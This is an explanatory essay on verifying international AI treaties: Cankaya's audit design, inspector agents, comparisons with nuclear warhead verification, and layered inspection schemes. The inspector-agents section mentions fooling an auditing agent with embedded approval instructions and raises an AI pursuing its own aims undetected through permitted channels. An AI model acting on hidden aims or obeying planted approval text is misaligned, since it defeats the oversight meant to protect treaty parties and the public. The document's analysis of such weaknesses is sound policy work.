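Data could also leave a monitored building without passing through the fibre, for example as radio emissions or small variations on the power lines. Cankaya proposes shielding, filters and deliberate noise to hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second rather than eliminate them. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. Text is much smaller, and if a token takes 16 bits, about 60 tokens could leak each second, or some 5 million a day. The limit would protect a model's weights and make large-scale hidden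 use impractical, but a host could still get out the answers to a few important questions.

The inspector could also check for hidden programs by filling the chips' memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen parts and timing the replies. A host that had kept space free for a hidden program would have to fetch some of the data from another machine, which takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with up to about 0.2 for reading local memory. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's main memory would take tens of minutes and filling its storage drives would take hours, during which the pod couldn't serve customers. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had yet shown that a probe on the network can tell the memory of one server from that of another.

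### False alarms

Cankaya's case for sampling rests on deterrence. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of being caught may outweigh the gain. This reasoning depends on what happens after a mismatch is found. The mismatch could result from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory, and the inspector can't tell which from the mismatch alone. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, but excusing faults would let a cheat pass violations off as faults.

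Suppose, for illustration, that innocent causes produce one mismatch in every 1,000 checks. An honest host that undergoes 3,000 checks a day would then average about three mismatches a day. A host that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of its work would average about six, three from innocent causes and three from violations. An honest host would have six or more on about 8 percent of days, so one such day proves little. Over a month, the totals would be about 90 and 180, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

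Patience therefore helps only if the parties know how often errors occur without cheating. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like. A host that planned to cheat could cause extra faults during these tests to make the normal error rate look high, so the inspector should measure that rate on equipment that the host doesn't control.

If the host can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit outright. The host could blame a broken disk, but it can prevent such data loss by keeping spare copies, so the rule seems fair. A mismatch in the recomputation or a disagreement between the audit computers leads only to an investigation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps for reaching a finding of error or malice, but leaves the steps themselves open as a partly political question.

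### Who judges what a workload was for

The audit computers can easily check that a host used an approved model by comparing the model's hash with a list of approved models. Cankaya's example treaty also bans certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, which take judgement to identify. Nobody could read millions of requests a day, so Cankaya proposes "inspector agents", AI models that examine each sampled exchange inside the audit room.

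Two readers of the forum version objected that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among these until the inspector learned to ignore the alarms. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are forbidden, and an agent flags 90 percent of those but also 1 percent of innocent requests. Among 3,000 sampled requests, it would flag about three forbidden ones and 30 innocent ones. A person would have to review all 33, and would therefore see customers' conversations that the audit room exists to protect. Cankaya doesn't answer this objection in the discussion, though the paper lists the agents' precision and their resistance to manipulation as open questions. A user could manipulate an agent, for example, by including text in a request that tells the agent to approve it.

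The agents could give a graded answer instead. Cankaya cites a scheme called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Restricting the answers limits what can leak, but it doesn't limit how often the auditor is wrong. A treaty that limited which models a host may run would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would leave harmful uses of approved models unchecked.

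Another reader pointed out that the design addresses only cheating by humans. An AI model that pursued its own aims through permitted channels would leave records that match every hash and can be reproduced exactly. The threat of being caught might not deter it either.

### What exists so far

By mid-2026, researchers had tested several parts separately. Cankaya had written proof-of-concept software that exactly reproduces a chip's rounding on other hardware, and had demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but had not yet made it efficient. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, had compared types of network tap, run a first experiment in wiping memory and begun studying whether splitters work reliably at the speeds of the fastest links. Hausenloy and Li had built an inspector agent from Anthropic's model Claude. The agent used power, temperature and similar readings to estimate a model's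 size and distinguish training from answering requests, which is much easier than judging a request's purpose.

Similar taps already exist commercially. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance, but none of these has to satisfy two hostile governments. The closest existing device to the active warden is a commercial network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a purpose-built circuit, which nobody has made.

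Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the gateway to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. As of their April paper, they had specified the gateway but not built it. Cankaya's June paper likewise describes the complete system as a design for critics to find flaws in on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

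## How monitoring chips differs from measuring warheads

Cankaya's case against a shared processor relies on the history of warhead verification, so its strength depends on how similar verifying AI chips is to verifying warheads. The two differ in almost every practical respect, and some of the differences favour AI chip verification.

| | Warheads | AI chips | AI verification is |
|---|---|---|---|
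| Question | Does the object have the right signature? | What did the chip compute, and was it allowed? | Harder |
| Complexity | 4,237 transistors in the simplest processor | 80 billion or more | Harder |
| Numbers | One container at a time | Millions of chips | Mostly harder |
| Duration | Minutes or hours | Years | Harder |
| Equipment maker | Usually the host | Often a foreign company | Mixed |
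| Secrets | Compact, sensitive for decades | Very large, often dated within years | Mostly easier |
| Treaty bar on sharing secrets | Yes, with non-nuclear states | None | Easier |
| Reference item | A real warhead | An approved program | Easier |
| Repeated checks | Tens at most | Potentially thousands a day | Easier |
| Undeclared sites | The device can't reveal them | The device can't reveal them | No different |

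### A changing question and a larger machine

Plutonium-239 always emits gamma rays at the same energies, so an inspector with a device like TRIS could run the same test for as long as a warhead type stayed in service. A chip, however, can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day. The inspector therefore has to find out which program ran and sometimes what the host used it for. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no obvious counterpart to this problem in nuclear arms control.

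The machine is also far more complex. Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as the processor in Princeton's Apple IIe barrier, and the company's later Blackwell chip has 208 billion. FlexHEG's guarantee processor and Cankaya's "instructor" are meant to keep the trusted part small, but that part still has to monitor or control the large part.

### Millions of chips, watched for years

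Sandia's TRADS measured a warhead in ten minutes, whereas an AI monitor would have to work for years in the host's building. There would also be far more chips to check than warheads. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone. At one minute per chip, one inspector working around the clock would need more than seven years to look at them all.

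In one way, chips are easier to verify than warheads, because one hidden warhead can destroy a city, whereas one hidden AI chip hardly matters. Baker and colleagues aim to verify only "large-scale" AI work, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. But if inspectors lost track of even 1 percent of those 4 million chips, 40,000 would be missing, enough for several clusters above that threshold.

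Few companies can make leading AI chips, and Baker notes that this supply chain is much more concentrated than uranium's. Inspectors would have fewer factories to watch and could count chips as they left. However, a host may have to run chips designed in the inspector's country, which could raise suspicions like those China voiced about Nvidia's H20. Ansari adds that the concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

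### What a leak would cost

A warhead design can stay sensitive for decades, because the physics doesn't change and a new nuclear state could still use an old design. Model weights lose value faster. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a stolen three-year-old model would have been trained with about a sixty-fourth of the computing power of the newest. But some AI secrets last longer. Customer records remain sensitive, and a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

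The size of the secret also affects how much leakage is tolerable. If an inspector knew that a warhead held less than 10 kilograms of plutonium, ten leaked bits would be enough to give the mass to the nearest 10 grams, whereas ten bits of a one-terabyte model would be worthless. A slow side channel that would ruin a warhead barrier may therefore be tolerable for weights, though not for an encryption key or a short description of a new training method. However, stolen weights are ready to use for anyone with enough chips to run the model, while someone with a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory.

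The inspector may also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A host that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. Harack argues that computers can handle such material better than human inspectors, because people remember what they see, whereas the parties can check that a program retains nothing. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that this can work between cooperating organisations.

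In warhead verification, designers could not establish whether the machine taking the measurements was running the program that the parties had examined. Harack acknowledges a similar limit and doubts that current confidential computing, which uses chip features to keep data private while a program runs, would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The law restricts AI verification less than warhead verification, since no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a government to show foreign inspectors a model's weights. Export controls, privacy laws and contracts may still prevent this, but governments can change them or negotiate exceptions. The parties could, for example, agree to protect new models strictly and open older ones to inspection, which would reduce the data that a device has to keep secret.

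### References and repeated checks

Inspectors cannot be certain that the warhead used to make a template is genuine. An approved AI program, by contrast, is a file whose copies are all identical. Inspectors can use a hash to detect a change to even a single bit, so the parties don't need the allowances that TRIS makes for ageing plutonium. They do need to agree that the program deserves approval, and to decide again each time the developer updates it. Updates may come every few weeks, whereas a warhead type can remain in service for decades.

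AI verification also has the advantage that checks can be repeated. An inspector can have a recorded computation rerun months later, but nobody can measure a warhead again once the host has dismantled it. This advantage doesn't yet extend to training, for which Cankaya has no equally good method.

### Sites that nobody declared

Even an information barrier that gave the right answer about every container the host presented would not detect a warhead in an unlisted bunker. AI monitors have the same limit. Cankaya and colleagues say that preventing undeclared computing is "fully outside" the scope of their gateway.

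Baker's history of IAEA inspections shows how serious this gap can be. The agency's standard agreements from the early 1970s focused on declared nuclear sites. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site covered by these agreements. Instead, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the inspections missed. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

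After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA and dozens of states agreed on Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places at short notice. The agency has still depended on outside help to know where to look. Baker identifies four countries where it investigated undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the country's military defeat.

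Hidden data centers would be harder to find than hidden uranium enrichment plants in one respect, because enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect outside a building, and AI chips leave no such trace. But large data centers use a lot of electricity and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for them with infrared satellite images, electricity data and customs records. It also lists ways to evade each method, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or putting the data center inside a power plant.

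Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more confident that large data centers can be detected, and gives the example of Amazon's 960-megawatt campus beside an American nuclear power station. A satellite would almost certainly spot a campus that size. But a data center that draws power directly from a power station might not appear in grid data, so inspectors would want more than one detection method.

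### Baker's conditional optimism

Baker argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. The argument covers only rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, examines whether each objection that governments raised in nuclear negotiations would be more serious for an AI treaty.

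Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases and let inspectors stand close to missiles whose warheads were under soft covers. Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting AI data centers below or close to what states already accept for nuclear inspections. Chip monitoring also lacks legal authority and precedent, but Baker notes that the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

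Baker argues that two preparations could turn the challenges "from unprecedented to historically manageable". Engineers have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments have to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later.

The political part of this argument is persuasive, but the technical part is weaker because the first preparation requires solving the problem that the warhead laboratories could not fully solve. An inspector who stands beside a covered warhead sees no secrets, while an AI monitor has to read secret data and report on it truthfully. Baker anticipates the objection that political history is weak evidence about technical problems, and replies that the preparations include solving those problems. This reply makes the argument consistent but doesn't show that engineers will succeed.

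The nuclear record also contains fewer tests of verification than it might seem. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type, but also reports that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof case to existing equipment would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace most of the old ones. Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more.

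### Six overlapping layers

Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed a verification scheme that doesn't rely on any single device. It has four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the host describes its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

A cheating host will choose the task at which inspectors are worst. Suppose inspectors would detect a violation 90 percent of the time in three of the tasks and 30 percent of the time in the fourth. The host would cheat in the fourth and be caught only 30 percent of the time, so improving a chip monitor from 90 to 99 percent would make no difference.

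Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods for every task, which they group into six layers:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar physical quantities
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three independent methods of monitoring chips each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time. With six methods, the figure would fall to 1.6 percent. One method could catch what another missed, whereas the checks in the 2009 UK–Norway warhead verification exercise were linked, so one failure would have undermined the rest.

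These percentages hold only if the methods are independent, and some of the six share weaknesses. Baker and colleagues expect that both the taps and the physical sensors would need a small group of trusted computers to analyse their data. If the two layers used the same computers, one hidden switch could defeat both. A government that chose its staff for loyalty, or threatened their families, could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

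The layers would also be ready at different times. Baker and colleagues think hosts could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. An early AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on people and intelligence agencies, as the IAEA has when looking for secret nuclear sites.

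### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison misleads more than it helps. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that uranium and AI chips have little important in common beyond being scarce physical inputs. It also argues that nuclear non-proliferation is much easier because there is a sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. This is a serious objection to rules about what AI may be used for, because inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, but no measurement of a chip shows whether its owner has military plans. The objection is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, which would apply to civil and military developers alike.

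AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That may be true of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", but the history of warhead-measuring devices should lower expectations.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and gives a broader reply to the objection that AI and nuclear technology differ. Many of the works use nuclear history as a warning or a source of concepts, which does not require the two technologies to be alike. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI because of a difference between them. These are reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that any particular nuclear method would work for AI.

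Mueller raises a more fundamental objection, which Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling computers in general. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. If the largest models could be trained this way, inspectors would have no conspicuous building to visit. Ansari says it is still unclear whether distributed training can keep up with leading models, but thinks large training runs could become less physically visible within a decade.

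Critics also point out that governments negotiated nuclear controls after Hiroshima but still disagree about the dangers of AI. Baker concedes that states are probably less willing to pay for AI verification, though this could change if the risks seemed more pressing.

### What inspectors could count instead

The INF Treaty, START and New START largely avoided secret measurements because negotiators chose limits that inspectors could check mostly by counting objects and measuring their lengths. Negotiators of an AI agreement could look for a quantity that is similarly easy to check.

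The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some quantities verifiable now or soon, including how much computing power goes to training rather than to running finished models. Petrie and colleagues suggest the number of operations in a training run as an early target. That number is simple to state, but measuring it, unlike counting the chips, requires a trusted monitor on them.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. A building with 100 chips would need more than three years of continuous work to reach the limit, so an inspector who has counted the chips has little reason to look inside them. A building with 10,000 chips could reach it in less than 12 days. Provided that the host did not link many small sites together, inspectors could therefore clear those sites by counting chips, much as New START inspectors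 used neutron counts to clear objects that were not warheads. They could not tell from a chip count what the large sites were doing.

Measuring electricity could serve a similar purpose if a treaty required a large site to stand idle. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 working chips draw 12 megawatts, and a meter reading near zero would show they were off without revealing anything secret. But the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted to halt dangerous AI development would let people keep using current AI applications, so most chips would stay on. A power meter alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that used power and network data to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against a host that disguised its work.

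Negotiators could instead limit computing power. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and capped each country's total. An AI treaty could similarly assign each type of chip a fixed amount of computing power and cap each country's total. Inspectors would need an accurate count of the chips but no access to the programs running on them.

Such a cap would gradually lose its effect, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering it, which would mean switching off chips that companies had already paid for. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing power could hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before those models' capabilities spread.
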